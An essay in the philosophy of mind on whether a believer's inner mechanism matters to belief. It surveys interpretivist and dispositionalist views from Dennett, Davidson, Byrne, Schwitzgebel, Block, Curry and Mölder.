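# Does it matter how a believer works inside? Ascriptivism and realism about belief

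## The question: does it matter how a believer works inside?

In the philosophy of mind, to believe something is, roughly, to take it to be true. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), classify belief as a propositional attitude, a stance that someone takes toward a proposition, which is whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, and one person may believe it while another doubts it. People have many beliefs that they aren't thinking about, such as the belief that they have heads. Philosophers disagree about what has to be true of a person, an animal or a machine for it to have such an attitude. Some think this depends only on what the believer does and would do, or on how a good interpreter would make sense of it. Others think it also depends on the processes inside the believer.

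Schwitzgebel illustrates the disagreement with an example in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan reacts to them just as Trina does, calling them hideous when asked, refusing to wear them, and thinking a little less of a friend's taste when the friend wears a pair. Jordan would also react as Trina would in situations that never arise. Then it turns out that Jordan, perhaps an unusual human or an alien who has joined human society, works quite differently inside. Schwitzgebel thinks this discovery could not show that Jordan has no opinion about dungarees, or no opinions at all. But he also stipulates that Jordan has the same conscious feelings as Trina, and without them he would count Jordan as at best a borderline believer.

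Much depends on what kind of difference the discovery reveals. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for their journals and behave just as they do, but whose psychology is engineered differently. For example, one species might reason directly in sentences of its spoken language, while the other first translates them into an inner code that displays their logical form. Block writes that denying the Martians intelligence on that ground would be "crude human chauvinism". But he also thinks that a system isn't intelligent if it produces sensible replies by finding each one in a stored table. He uses the name psychologism for the general doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of inner processing that produces it. The doctrine requires only that at least one kind of mechanism rule out intelligence, so intelligent beings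 need not share a mechanism. Block is writing about intelligence, by which he means having thought or reason. Applying his argument to belief takes a further step, though a short one if a thing without thought has no beliefs either.

### Being a believer, and believing this rather than that

Someone who asks whether Jordan really believes that dungarees are hideous may have one of two doubts. They may suspect that Jordan has other beliefs but not this one, because Jordan merely finds dungarees unfashionable. Or they may doubt that Jordan is the kind of thing that has beliefs at all. The first doubt concerns what makes it true that a believer believes one thing rather than another, and the second concerns what makes something a believer.

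Evidence about whether someone has beliefs at all may not bear on what they believe, and vice versa. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne mentions the case of someone who turns out to be a hollow shell controlled from Mars. This discovery might lead us to deny that he believes anything, but it would not help us choose between "hideous" and "unfashionable". Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, gives an example that works the other way. A future brain scanner finds in Andi's head an inner sentence that means "giraffes are born six feet tall", but Andi would guess three feet at most and would be surprised if a zookeeper corrected her. It is puzzling what Andi believes about giraffes, but we need not doubt that she has beliefs.

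Philosophers often answer both questions at once. Daniel Dennett does so in a passage that Byrne quotes. He says that to be a believer is to be a system whose behaviour others can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and "hence" to believe a particular thing is for that belief to figure in the most predictive interpretation. The "hence" marks the second claim as following from the first. But someone could accept the second claim as an account of which beliefs a believer has, reject the first, and require a believer to meet some further condition on how it works inside. This mixed view is available only if the two questions are separated.

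### What makes it true and what helps us find out

A watermark is evidence that a banknote is genuine, but the note is genuine because the central bank issued it. Even a perfect copy of the watermark would not make a forged note genuine. Similarly, a fact is evidentially relevant to belief if it helps us find out whether a system believes something, and constitutively relevant if it is part of what makes it true that the system believes it.

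Everyone can agree that inner workings are sometimes evidence of what someone believes. A dispositionalist holds that to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. She may still want to look inside Jordan, because if the mechanism covers only the situations in which people have so far observed Jordan, then Jordan lacks the dispositions that the record suggested. Someone who thinks that beliefs are inner states will still judge by behaviour most of the time, because there is nothing else to go by. The two disagree over whether a general disposition to act as though something were so is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, "tantamount" to believing it or only an outward sign of the belief.

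In Block's everyday example of misleading evidence, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and seems a genius, until we learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. Once we know his method, his play is no longer evidence of genius. But the case does not by itself show that method is constitutively relevant. Jones would presumably lose to a single grandmaster in an empty room, and a dispositionalist can cite that to explain why he is no genius. Refuting the dispositionalist requires a case in which the verdict changes with the mechanism while every disposition stays the same.

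A mechanism can also be necessary to cause a trait without being part of what the trait is. Schwitzgebel compares belief with extraversion. Extraverts have brains that make them talkative and fond of parties, but on his account, being an extravert is just having a pattern of talking a lot and of enjoying and seeking company. Anything with the same pattern would therefore be equally extraverted, whatever produced it.

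This is easy to confuse with supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. Most parties to the dispute can accept that beliefs supervene on physical facts about the believer and its surroundings. Byrne shows how someone who explains belief through interpretation could reach that conclusion. An interpreter would interpret two subjects differently only if they or their environments differed physically, so if her verdicts match the facts about belief, those facts cannot differ without a physical difference either. The dispute is over the narrower claim that beliefs supervene on dispositions, so that Trina and Jordan, if they share every disposition, must share every belief. Even that would not show that dispositions constitute belief, because two things can vary together without one consisting in the other. This is why Schwitzgebel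 asks for constitution and regards supervenience as too weak.

### Behaviourism, functionalism and the meaning of "inside"

Philosophical behaviourists identify a belief with a pattern of actual and potential outward behaviour. On the simplest version, to believe that it will rain is to be disposed to do things such as take an umbrella and bring in the washing. The standard objection is that only people who also want to stay dry have these dispositions, so the definition has to mention other mental states.

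Functionalists include those other states in their account of belief. They hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes, including its effects on other mental states. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. Together with a desire for something red to wear, that belief tends to cause an intention to put the shirt on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a hard drive, which is a hard drive because of what it does in a computer, whether it is plastic or steel and whether it uses magnetic tape or lasers.

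"How it works inside" can refer to the material, which functionalists consider secondary, to the causal organisation of inner states, which they care about a great deal, or to the particular style of processing that worries Block. Calling someone a functionalist does not settle where she stands on Jordan, because the label covers both Dennett and Jerry Fodor, who held that beliefs are sentences in an inner language of thought.

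### Two axes

The dispute involves two separate issues. One is whether ascription makes beliefs what they are, and the other is whether inner mechanism is constitutively relevant to them. Picturing the dispute as a single line, with interpreters and behaviour at one end and brains and mechanisms at the other, conflates the two.

Ascriptivists, who often call themselves interpretivists, answer yes to the first. They hold that having a belief consists in its being correct, by the standards for interpreting a subject, to ascribe that belief. Byrne uses an imagined figure, the Ideal Interpreter, to state a close relative of the view:

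*x* believes that *p* if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter, were there one, would be disposed to ascribe to *x* the belief that *p*.

She is an idealised human being, and she can't start out knowing what *x* believes, or the formula would be trivial. Byrne takes the formula to state only that its two sides match and that we can know this a priori, without observation. He denies that it tells us what the facts about belief are made of. Other ascriptivists claim that it does. Mölder, in *Belief*, defends this stronger claim by contrasting beliefs with boulders. A boulder is a rock more than 25.6 centimetres across, and once people have fixed that convention, they need only a tape measure to tell whether a rock is a boulder. With belief, he argues, someone still has to fit together the subject's behaviour, circumstances, background and other attitudes in each new case, so meeting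 the conditions for the word "believes" already involves interpretation.

The formula allows the interpreter to look inside, though Dennett and Donald Davidson, the best-known defenders of such views, think she doesn't need to. Byrne points out that if being a shell controlled from Mars would disqualify someone as a believer, we can simply tell the interpreter about it. Some versions take inner facts into account from the start. *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (Pautz 2021) sets out J. R. G. Williams's theory, on which having a core belief requires being in a distinct inner state of a repeatable kind. To explain desire, Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, also counts how pleasant or unpleasant experiences feel among the facts that ground correct interpretation.

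Someone can also deny that mechanism matters without appealing to interpreters. Byrne gives a deliberately crude example, a theory on which to believe that snow is white is to be disposed to produce the words "snow is white". One could add an interpreter who reads off the dispositions, but she would make no difference.

Philosophers disagree about how to classify Schwitzgebel's view. He holds that to believe something is to match the dispositional stereotype for that belief closely enough. The stereotype is the cluster of reactions that ordinary people would regard as typical of the belief. Krzysztof Posłajko thinks nothing in this view makes beliefs depend on anyone's interpretation. Curry (2023) replies in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* that the stereotypes are themselves interpretive models, and that without them nothing would pick out one bundle of dispositions as a belief.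 He compares this to nutrition. In a world without digestive systems, a peach would keep its chemistry but would not be nutritious.

| Position | Does ascription make beliefs what they are? | Is inner mechanism constitutively relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Yes | No |
| Davidson | Yes | No |
| Schwitzgebel | Disputed: no for Posłajko, yes for Curry | No, though conscious experience is relevant |
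| Block | Not his question | Yes, for intelligence: some processing rules it out |
| Representationalists, such as Fodor | No | Yes: believing requires an inner representation in the right role |
| Mixed view | Yes, for which beliefs a believer has | Yes on some versions, for what can be a believer; others look to experience |

Conscious experience is hard to place in the table because it is inner in an obvious sense, but a philosopher can insist that it matters to belief, as Schwitzgebel does, without caring what architecture produces it.

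### Two senses of "realism"

The word "realism" causes similar confusion. In *True Believers*, Dennett contrasts two views of belief. For a realist, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether she has a certain virus. For what he calls an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether she has style or talent, and the answer depends on the asker's interests.

Realism about belief can mean that beliefs are inner states, or that facts about belief hold whatever anyone judges. Both ideas fit a virus, which is inside the patient and is there whatever the doctor thinks. The equator, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how the second could hold without the first. There is no line on the ground, but whether a country lies on the equator doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A dispositionalist whose account of belief doesn't appeal to interpreters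 can think of belief in much the same way, and so be a realist only in the second sense.

The second sense is harder for the ascriptivist. If correct ascription depended on whatever some observer happened to judge, people would have beliefs only relative to observers. Byrne explains that the ascriptivist can avoid this by modelling the Ideal Interpreter on human beings as they actually are, so that anyone who disagrees with her is mistaken. The facts about belief would then have been the same even if our habits of judgement had been different. All of Trina's friends could therefore be wrong about what she thinks of dungarees, though the Ideal Interpreter could not be. Curry accepts more dependence on interpreters, since he holds that a world without them would contain no beliefs.

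Realism about believers is the separate view that whether something is a believer at all is a fact about the thing itself, determined partly by its inner organisation. Someone can hold this view without thinking that each belief is a separate state inside the head. She might think that whether Jordan believes anything depends partly on Jordan's inner organisation, but that the best interpretation determines what Jordan believes about dungarees.

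## How ascription could settle what someone believes

Anyone can ascribe any belief to anyone, so an ascriptivist needs a standard for which ascriptions are correct. Dennett's standard is how well the ascriptions let us predict what the subject does, while Davidson's is how well they make sense of the subject as a rational agent. Both explain their standards by describing how an interpreter would work if she started without knowing what the subject believes.

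### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to know what it will do next. In principle, she could take what he calls the physical stance and trace the effects of her last move through the circuits until the machine prints its reply. Nobody could do this in practice, because a computer has too many physical variables to track. The physical stance is more useful when something has gone wrong. If there is flood water in the machine, for example, she can predict that it won't work at all.

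She could also take the design stance, which means assuming that each part will work as designed and ignoring what it is made of. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions by hand to work out the move. People use the design stance when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions fail when a part breaks.

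Dennett thought that the best chess programs of the time were already too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. But the player can still ask what the computer's best move would be. Suppose her bishop is attacking its queen, and the queen can escape. If she assumes that the computer has the goal of winning and information about where the pieces are, she can predict that it will move the queen, whatever calculations lead it to do so. This is the intentional stance. The prediction can fail even when the machine is working properly, because the program may have a weakness that a fully rational player would not. Many positions also have no single best move, but Dennett later estimated that only about half a dozen of the legal moves are usually worth considering, so the player can disregard the rest.

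In 1971 Dennett wrote that someone could call the computer's beliefs "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" and still make the same predictions. He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs.

### From a method of prediction to a theory of belief

In *True Believers*, Dennett presents the intentional stance as a general strategy with four steps. We decide to treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose, work out what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of its beliefs. His earlier paper applies the same reasoning to a mouse that can see a cat waiting at the mousehole on the left and cheese at the one on the right. The mouse ought to believe that the cat and the cheese are in those places, and to want food and safety. So we expect it to go right, even if we know nothing about how psychologists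 train mice.

To work out what something ought to believe, Dennett starts with the rule that we should attribute to it all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. If a man was watching while someone loaded a gun, we find it very hard to accept that he didn't know about the bullets. The rule has to be limited to relevant truths because people miss most of what they could notice. For example, Dennett says he doesn't usually know the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in a room, though he could easily find out.

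This rule yields only true beliefs, but everyone also has some false ones. Dennett holds that a false belief needs a special history, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. A man who falsely believes that there is a snake on the barstool may also believe, correctly, that he seems to see a snake and that he is sitting in a bar, close to the stool. Dennett guesses that, if we could count beliefs, the rule would cover more than nine-tenths of anyone's beliefs.

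The rules for desires are similar. We start with the desires any person ought to have, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and then add desires for whatever she believes to be the best means to them. Speech lets us attribute much more specific desires. For example, a diner can tell us that she wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, which nobody could work out by watching her if she stayed silent.

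We also begin by assuming that the subject is perfectly rational, and we lower our estimate when she makes mistakes. Without some assumption of rationality, we could not predict what she would do from her beliefs, because we could not rule out her doing something utterly stupid. Sometimes we drop the assumption. Dennett describes an asylum attendant who manages a patient by exploiting the patient's habit of doing the opposite of what anyone suggests. The attendant is using something closer to the design stance.

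Dennett goes beyond describing how people predict one another. He also makes a claim he calls "perverse", that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. This has odd consequences, because the strategy works to some extent on thermostats and on clams, which keep their shells closed as long as they "believe" there is danger about. Dennett accepts these consequences. He thinks it would be futile to try to separate things that really have beliefs from things we merely find it handy to treat as if they did, and he regards the difference between a thermostat and a person as a very large difference of degree.

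Dennett does not want to count his lectern as a believer. Someone could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world, wants above all to stay there, and therefore doesn't move. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up its beliefs to fit, so adopting the intentional stance gives us no new power to predict. But a clever enough engineer also knows in advance what a thermostat will do, and a physicist who knew everything about our particles could predict what we will do without ascribing beliefs to us. It seems to follow that we are believers only relative to people who know less than this physicist. Dennett answers that we are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but that whether it would succeed is an objective fact. He argues that the physicist would miss real patterns in our behaviour if she did not adopt it.

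Dennett leaves inner mechanism out of his test, although he thinks that only something with a suitably complicated interior could pass it the way people do.

### Radical interpretation

Dennett's strategy relies heavily on what people say, and so on an interpreter who understands them. According to *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, Davidson asks what an observer could know that would enable her to interpret a speaker if she began knowing neither his language nor his attitudes. He calls this radical interpretation, and he developed it from W. V. Quine's question about how someone could translate a completely unknown language. Davidson's interpreter has to work out what the speaker's words mean, whereas translation only pairs the expressions of one language with those of another. Someone could own a German–Finnish dictionary without understanding a word of either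 language.

The interpreter's evidence is that the speaker holds certain sentences true in certain circumstances. She might notice, for example, that Kurt holds "es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. If she knew that Kurt was expressing his belief about the weather, she could infer that the sentence means that it is raining. If she knew what the sentence meant, she could infer what Kurt believed. But she begins without knowing either. Davidson's solution, quoted in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas), is to find "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". This method is the principle of charity, by which she interprets Kurt as largely rational, with largely true beliefs.

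The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter assumes that Kurt responds to the same features of the world as she would, and is usually right about them. If it is raining when Kurt says "es regnet", he probably believes that it is raining, and the sentence probably means that. Under the principle of coherence, she assumes that his beliefs are fairly consistent. If he accepts "es regnet nicht" whenever he rejects "es regnet", then "nicht" is probably a word for negation.

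As her theory of Kurt's language improves, she can use it to find beliefs she could not have assumed he had. Suppose that one morning he holds "es regnet" true under a clear sky, while a neighbour's hose is spraying his window. If her interpretation has worked well on many other occasions, it makes more sense to conclude that Kurt has made an understandable mistake than that the sentence means something else. She chooses meanings and beliefs together and judges the combination by how well it fits everything he says and does. This is why Davidson does not regard charity as optional. If the interpreter could suppose that Kurt was wrong about everything, she could make "es regnet" mean anything she liked.

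Byrne doubts that Davidson is entitled to start from the interpreter's knowledge of which sentences Kurt holds true. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude towards it. If the interpreter may not begin by knowing Kurt's beliefs or what his words mean, it is unclear why she may begin by knowing this attitude. Byrne grants Davidson the starting point for the sake of argument.

In a passage that Byrne quotes, Davidson writes that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs. He also argues against scepticism by supposing an interpreter who knows everything about the world. Charity requires her to judge most of Kurt's beliefs true, and since she is never wrong about the world, most of his beliefs must be true.

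### Two interpreters

Byrne calls Dennett's interpreter the Homely Interpreter. This interpreter uses the methods that ordinary people use to work out what others believe, but she never misapplies them, loses concentration or gets the physical facts wrong. We can imagine her as an invisible onlooker, or as someone at home watching hidden-camera films of the subject. She has to see the subject or a recording of him, because our ordinary methods depend on perception. Byrne compares her to someone judging whether a painting is beautiful, who would get no help from even a complete list of the colours at each point of the canvas.

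Davidson's Radical Interpreter works more like a scientist visiting a strange land. Her evidence consists of statements about which sentences the speaker held true in which circumstances. Byrne thinks someone could write these statements down and send them to her, so she would not need to go near the speaker and could even be alone in another possible world.

They also disagree about which creatures have beliefs. Dennett attributes beliefs to mice, whereas Davidson thinks only creatures with a language have them. His view rests partly on what he calls triangulation, in which two speakers respond to each other and to the same objects. When a child says "table", the causes include a table, a ray of light and an image on the retina. Davidson argues that the word refers to the table because the table is the common cause of the child's response and ours, and that without a second person, nothing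 would determine what the word was about. Byrne finds this hard to believe, because it seems to imply that if nobody ever heard him say "chair", nothing would determine what he was referring to.

### What the Ideal Interpreter may know

Despite these differences, Byrne finds the same thesis in both philosophers: someone has a belief if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to ascribe it, and we can know this a priori. The a priori condition is essential. If we discovered by observation that a psychologist was never wrong about her patients' beliefs, we would learn how good she was at her job but nothing about the nature of belief.

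Byrne compares the thesis to the moral thesis that a state of affairs is good if and only if an idealised impartial human being would judge it good. Many people find it odd to suppose there could be moral facts that even such a person could never discover. Byrne's interpretivist says something similar about facts about belief.

An ideal geologist who already knew the age of every rock would always give the right age, but this would not show that the ages of rocks have any special connection with geologists. That is why the interpreter can't start out knowing what the subject believes, and why we can't define her as never wrong about beliefs. We can tell her that the subject sweated, blinked or raised his arm, but not that he waved to greet a friend, because this would tell her something about what he had in mind.

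This restriction still lets us tell her how the subject works inside, as long as we can describe it without mentioning anyone's beliefs. That includes anything that would disqualify him as a believer, such as being a shell controlled from Mars. So Byrne's formula doesn't settle whether inner mechanism can disqualify a believer. Dennett and Davidson think it can't, but they need a separate reason for that view.

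The formula is also circular in one respect. It explains when someone has a belief by appealing to what an interpreter would judge, and judging something is, roughly, forming a belief about it. This circularity is one of Byrne's reasons for denying that the formula explains what beliefs consist in.

### Strange believers

Byrne argues that the formula is false, because some possible believers have beliefs that the Homely Interpreter would not discover. One of them emits rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near him. Asking what she would say about him if he stopped emitting the rays may not help, because his beliefs might then change and she would be describing the wrong state of mind. He might live in a world where, by a law of nature, certain beliefs produce the rays, so that without the rays he would have different beliefs. Or he might have good evidence that he emits the rays,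 and so have a belief about them that he would lose if they stopped.

Other believers might be impossible to observe, because they are invisible, smaller than anything a microscope can show, or so large that nobody could see more than a small part of them. We could give the interpreter extraordinary powers of perception, but then the subject might have such powers too. Byrne imagines a subject who would notice any interpreter, however careful she was, and who believes on overwhelming evidence that nobody is perceiving him. He would stop believing this as soon as an interpreter looked at him, so she could never find the belief.

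A revised formula, modelled on Crispin Wright's work, deals with this last case by covering only what the subject would believe if an interpreter were present. He would then believe that someone was observing him, and the interpreter could discover this. But the revised formula no longer covers people whom nobody is interpreting, which is almost everyone almost all the time. It also doesn't help with the rays, since the interpreter would still be confused.

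These cases don't threaten Davidson's view if Byrne is right that the Radical Interpreter can stay in her laboratory, because there the rays can't reach her and the subject can't notice her.

### The problem of language

Byrne's objection about language applies to both interpreters. The Homely Interpreter can't understand what a Chinese speaker believes about politics unless she understands Chinese. If we give her knowledge of Chinese at the start, we tell her a good deal about what its speakers believe. Otherwise she has to learn the language by everyday methods of interpretation, and Byrne sees little hope of showing that an idealised version of himself, transported to China, would be bound to succeed.

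Davidson gives his interpreter methods designed for this task, but he has to show that they would work for every possible speaker. Byrne can't find a clear argument for this in Davidson's writings, so he constructs one from a remark that meaning must be publicly available. Its first premise is that a language can't be private, in that other people must be able to know what its sentences mean. The second is that our reasons for thinking we understand someone rest on observing their behaviour. The conclusion is that it must be possible to learn any language by observing someone who speaks it.

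He objects that when we observe people, we usually see them asking for things or making claims, as well as moving their bodies and producing sounds. If "behaviour" includes asking and claiming, the interpreter already knows something of what people have in mind. If it doesn't, it is far from obvious that our understanding rests on behaviour alone. He also argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because someone could know what the sentences of a language mean without having learned it. Human beings learn their languages, but we know this from experience, and there might be creatures that are born speaking theirs.

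Even the conclusion that we could learn a language by observing some speaker or other would not be enough for Davidson. He needs the interpreter to work out the beliefs of whichever person she is interpreting. If that person hardly ever talks, she may not hear enough to learn his language.

One could instead defend a weaker thesis, that the interpreter may miss some of a subject's beliefs but the subject really has any belief she ascribes. A taciturn subject is not a counterexample to this thesis. Byrne rejects it because what people actually do is often too little to settle what they believe, so the interpreter would also need to know what they would have done in other circumstances. He calls this the problem of actuality.

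### Doing without the interpreter

None of this shows that inner mechanism matters. The believer who emits rays has beliefs that the interpreter can't discover, but those beliefs might still depend entirely on how he is disposed to behave. Byrne says that his objections don't assume otherwise: "Interpretivism is the target, not behaviourism." A philosopher who thinks mechanism is irrelevant can therefore accept all of Byrne's objections and leave interpreters out of the account of belief.

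The philosopher David Lewis had already reformulated Davidson's problem so that an interpreter was not essential to it. He wanted to know how the physical facts about a person determine what that person believes, not how anyone could find out. Like Davidson, he thought that the correct attributions are those that make the person rational in the circumstances. But whether a set of beliefs would do this doesn't depend on whether an observer could discover that it does. Lewis's version also allows mechanism to matter, since he was a functionalist and thought that having a belief requires an appropriate causal organisation.

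*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* gives another reason not to tie belief to what an interpreter could find out. If there were creatures very like us that could see ultraviolet light, as bees do, we would want to ascribe to them beliefs about ultraviolet colours, even though we can't see these colours ourselves. An interpreter could do so if she knew some optics. But once we let her use scientific theory as well as her eyes, there seems to be no principled place to stop, and the limits on what she knows no longer help to determine what the creatures believe. The paper concludes that an interpreter's point of view has a place in our method for thinking about belief, but doesn't help to make it true that anyone believes anything.

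Two recent ascriptivists, Curry and Mölder, resist this conclusion. Both try to explain why beliefs depend on interpretation, but neither relies on the kind of interpreter Byrne attacks.

### Whose standards count?

Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, describes a priest and a deacon who disagree about whether a member of their church believes in the resurrection. The deacon concludes that she doesn't, because she said during Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". The priest concludes that she does, because she attends Mass every Sunday, professes her faith in the Apostles' Creed and never misses a parish barbecue. Curry stipulates that the two men agree about how she behaves, what she is thinking at any moment and how she feels.

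For Dennett, the parishioner believes in the resurrection if the priest's way of interpreting his parishioners lets him predict more of what they do over the years than the other man can, and no other way would do better. If the two men predict equally well in the long run, there is no fact about whether she believes it. Davidson leaves less room for such a result. He compares rival interpretations to temperature scales. A day's temperature has a different number on each scale, but whether it is freezing doesn't depend on the scale. For him, the correct interpretation of the parishioner is the one that makes the most sense of her as a rational person, and at least one of the two men is missing some evidence or reasoning badly.

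The philosopher Timothy Schroeder doubts that standards of this kind tell us anything special about belief. There are also better and worse ways to interpret radio signals from quasars, but nobody thinks that quasars depend on standards of interpretation. Curry replies that, according to Davidson, an astronomer who applies poor standards is still making claims about quasars, whereas someone who doesn't try to find the parishioner intelligible isn't ascribing beliefs to her.

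Curry himself doesn't think that either standard is part of what belief is. He argues from recent work in philosophy and psychology that people ascribe beliefs by many standards, which vary between cultures. Ascriptivists could respond by listing these standards and saying which one applies in each context, or they could stop treating any standard as part of what belief is. Curry prefers the second response. On his view, beliefs exist relative to the models that people use when they ascribe them. The priest and the deacon may therefore both be right, because the parishioner believes in the resurrection relative to the priest's model and disbelieves it relative to the deacon's.

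The variety of standards does not establish this, since some people may be using bad ones. Curry replies that a model can serve people's purposes less well than another and still describe beliefs correctly. His view also accommodates strange believers. An invisible man can fit someone's model of a person who thinks it is raining, even if nobody is in a position to notice. But the view is open to an objection that Williams has raised against Dennett. The account is circular if truths about one person's beliefs hold only relative to another person's perspective, and that perspective consists partly of the other person's own beliefs.

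### Why a dispositionalist might need interpretation

Posłajko argues that a dispositional account of belief would be simpler if it left interpretation out. In his 2023 reply, Curry points out that a person has countless dispositions, most of them irrelevant to any given belief. Someone who believes that it will rain may be disposed to carry an umbrella, to feel annoyed about a picnic, to tell her neighbour to bring in the washing, and to sneeze near cats. A dispositionalist has to explain why the first three belong together and the fourth doesn't, and what makes the resulting group a belief. The dispositionalist also has to explain how someone who never carries an umbrella and has no neighbours can believe the same thing.

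She could say that a single inner state produces all the relevant dispositions. But then her theory becomes the view that to believe something is to be in that state. She could say that evolution selected certain groups of dispositions for a purpose. Curry thinks this is no simpler than appealing to interpretation, because it makes a person's present beliefs depend on the distant past. Or she could adopt the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's definition, on which to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act as if it were so. Curry thinks this is too imprecise to handle people who have only some of the dispositions. The remaining option is that people's shared models of what a believer is like determine which dispositions belong together. He compares this to money. Metal discs, pieces of coloured paper and entries in a digital ledger have little in common, but they can belong to one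 currency because of how people treat them.

This is a serious problem for a dispositionalist who wants to ignore mechanism, but it is less clear that Curry's solution makes beliefs themselves depend on interpreters. He says without folk models there would be no principled reason to call a set of dispositions a belief. But without geologists there would be no reason to have the word "boulder", and the rocks would still be just as large. Perhaps people's models only determine which patterns the word "belief" refers to, and the patterns would exist anyway. Curry denies this because he thinks only interpretation unites these dispositions into a kind. His opponent can agree that they don't form a natural kind and still say that a person would have every one of them in a world without interpreters.

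### How interpretation could constitute belief

Mölder holds that people have exactly the mental states that are canonically ascribable to them. A canonical ascription coherently combines information about a person's behaviour, surroundings, background and other mental states, and would not need revision if someone actually made it. A hasty or whimsical ascription doesn't meet this standard.

The definition is meant to avoid a dilemma that Posłajko poses for ascriptivists. If the interpreter whose verdicts make beliefs what they are has only ordinary abilities, she can't be mistaken. If she has ideal abilities, her verdicts may be very different from anything people would say about one another. Mölder allows for mistakes, because many ordinary ascriptions aren't canonical. But he also accepts a range of ascriptions that fall short of what an ideal interpreter would produce, so ordinary people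 can in principle ascribe beliefs correctly.

Posłajko objects that this account no longer makes beliefs depend on interpretation, because nobody has to make the ascription, and it is hard to see how an interpretation that never takes place could constitute anything. Mölder replies that having a belief is just being correctly describable in certain terms, so a belief only has to be ascribable to someone for them to have it.

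He also argues that we can't do without the interpreter. His contrast with boulders is meant to show that weighing the evidence about a person's beliefs takes a skill that nobody could write down as a set of rules. If the parishioner stays silent during the Creed one Sunday, she might have doubts or only a sore throat, and there is no formula for how much her silence should count.

Mölder may well be right about the skill, but it doesn't follow that beliefs consist in being interpretable. Doctors often recognise a disease by judgement they can't reduce to rules, and the patient has the disease whether or not anyone could recognise it. Mölder treats belief differently because he already holds that there is nothing more to having a belief than fitting the description. A philosopher who thinks that beliefs are inner states, or patterns of dispositions, will reject that claim and treat the interpreter's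 skill as a way of finding out about those states or patterns.

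## Why behavioural dispositions might be enough

Byrne illustrates the problem of actuality with a man walking alone on a forest path who glimpses a rabbit and thinks, "a rabbit". He has seen plenty of rabbits and is absorbed in thoughts about one of Quine's books, so he doesn't react. By the end of the walk he has forgotten the rabbit, and he would sincerely say that he hadn't seen one. He believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead, but he behaved exactly as he would have if he had missed it. An interpreter who knew only his actual movements would at best be undecided, and might take his word for it and conclude that he never had the belief.

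Byrne is sure the walker had the belief, if only because it might have affected what he did. Suppose the walker dislikes rabbits and likes to help people. If he had met a rabbit hunter a moment later, he would have told her where to look. So what he believed must depend partly on what he would have done in situations that never arose.

The same problem arises when someone does behave like a believer. A guest looks at a cup in good light, says there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. She might still think the cup is an illusion and be pretending that the trick has fooled her. Nothing she actually does rules this out, but she would presumably behave differently from an ordinary guest if she thought the trickster had gone home.

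Byrne counts this against interpretivism, since neither ordinary people nor anthropologists know a huge amount about what their subjects would have done. It is not a problem for a dispositionalist whose theory doesn't involve interpreters.

### What we learn by looking inside

Byrne argues that we can't know a priori that looking in the walker's head would reveal the missing belief. He imagines an interpreter who knows that there was an image of a rabbit on the walker's retina, and even that a light bulb marked "rabbit" lit up in his brain at that moment. We would also need to know what the bulb does. If people whose bulbs are lit usually tell rabbit hunters where to look, the bulb is good evidence that the walker would have done so too. If it lights up at anything small and brown, we learn much less from it.

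That makes the bulb evidence of the belief, but not yet part of what the belief is. Gilbert Ryle, who helped start the trend towards dispositional accounts of the mind, took a purely dispositional view even of brittleness. According to Block, Ryle thought that brittleness does not cause a glass to break, and that calling a glass brittle only means that it breaks easily.

A dispositionalist can treat the walker's belief in the same way. To refute her, an opponent would need two walkers with all the same dispositions but different beliefs. The rabbit case has only one walker and an incomplete record of his behaviour.

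Her opponent might object that something in the walker must sustain the dispositions. In *Superficialism about Belief* (2020), Schwitzgebel agrees that "some underlying architectural facts or other" must give rise to the pattern of dispositions, where architecture is the way a mind's parts and processes fit together. But he denies that it matters which architectural facts these are, as long as they produce the right pattern.

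### Two objections to defining belief by behaviour

Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach raised the standard objection to behaviourism, that beliefs lead to action only in combination with other attitudes. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) illustrates the point with Geronimo, who believes his aunt will arrive at the railway station in twenty-five minutes. He is disposed to go and meet her only if he wants to pick her up and isn't too confused about how to get there.

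Definitions of desire have the same problem. In Block's example, a man who wants an ice-cream cone won't take one you offer him if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or if he would rather go without than owe you a favour. We have to mention desires to say what a belief disposes someone to do, and vice versa, so a behaviourist who defines them one at a time will never get rid of the mental terms.

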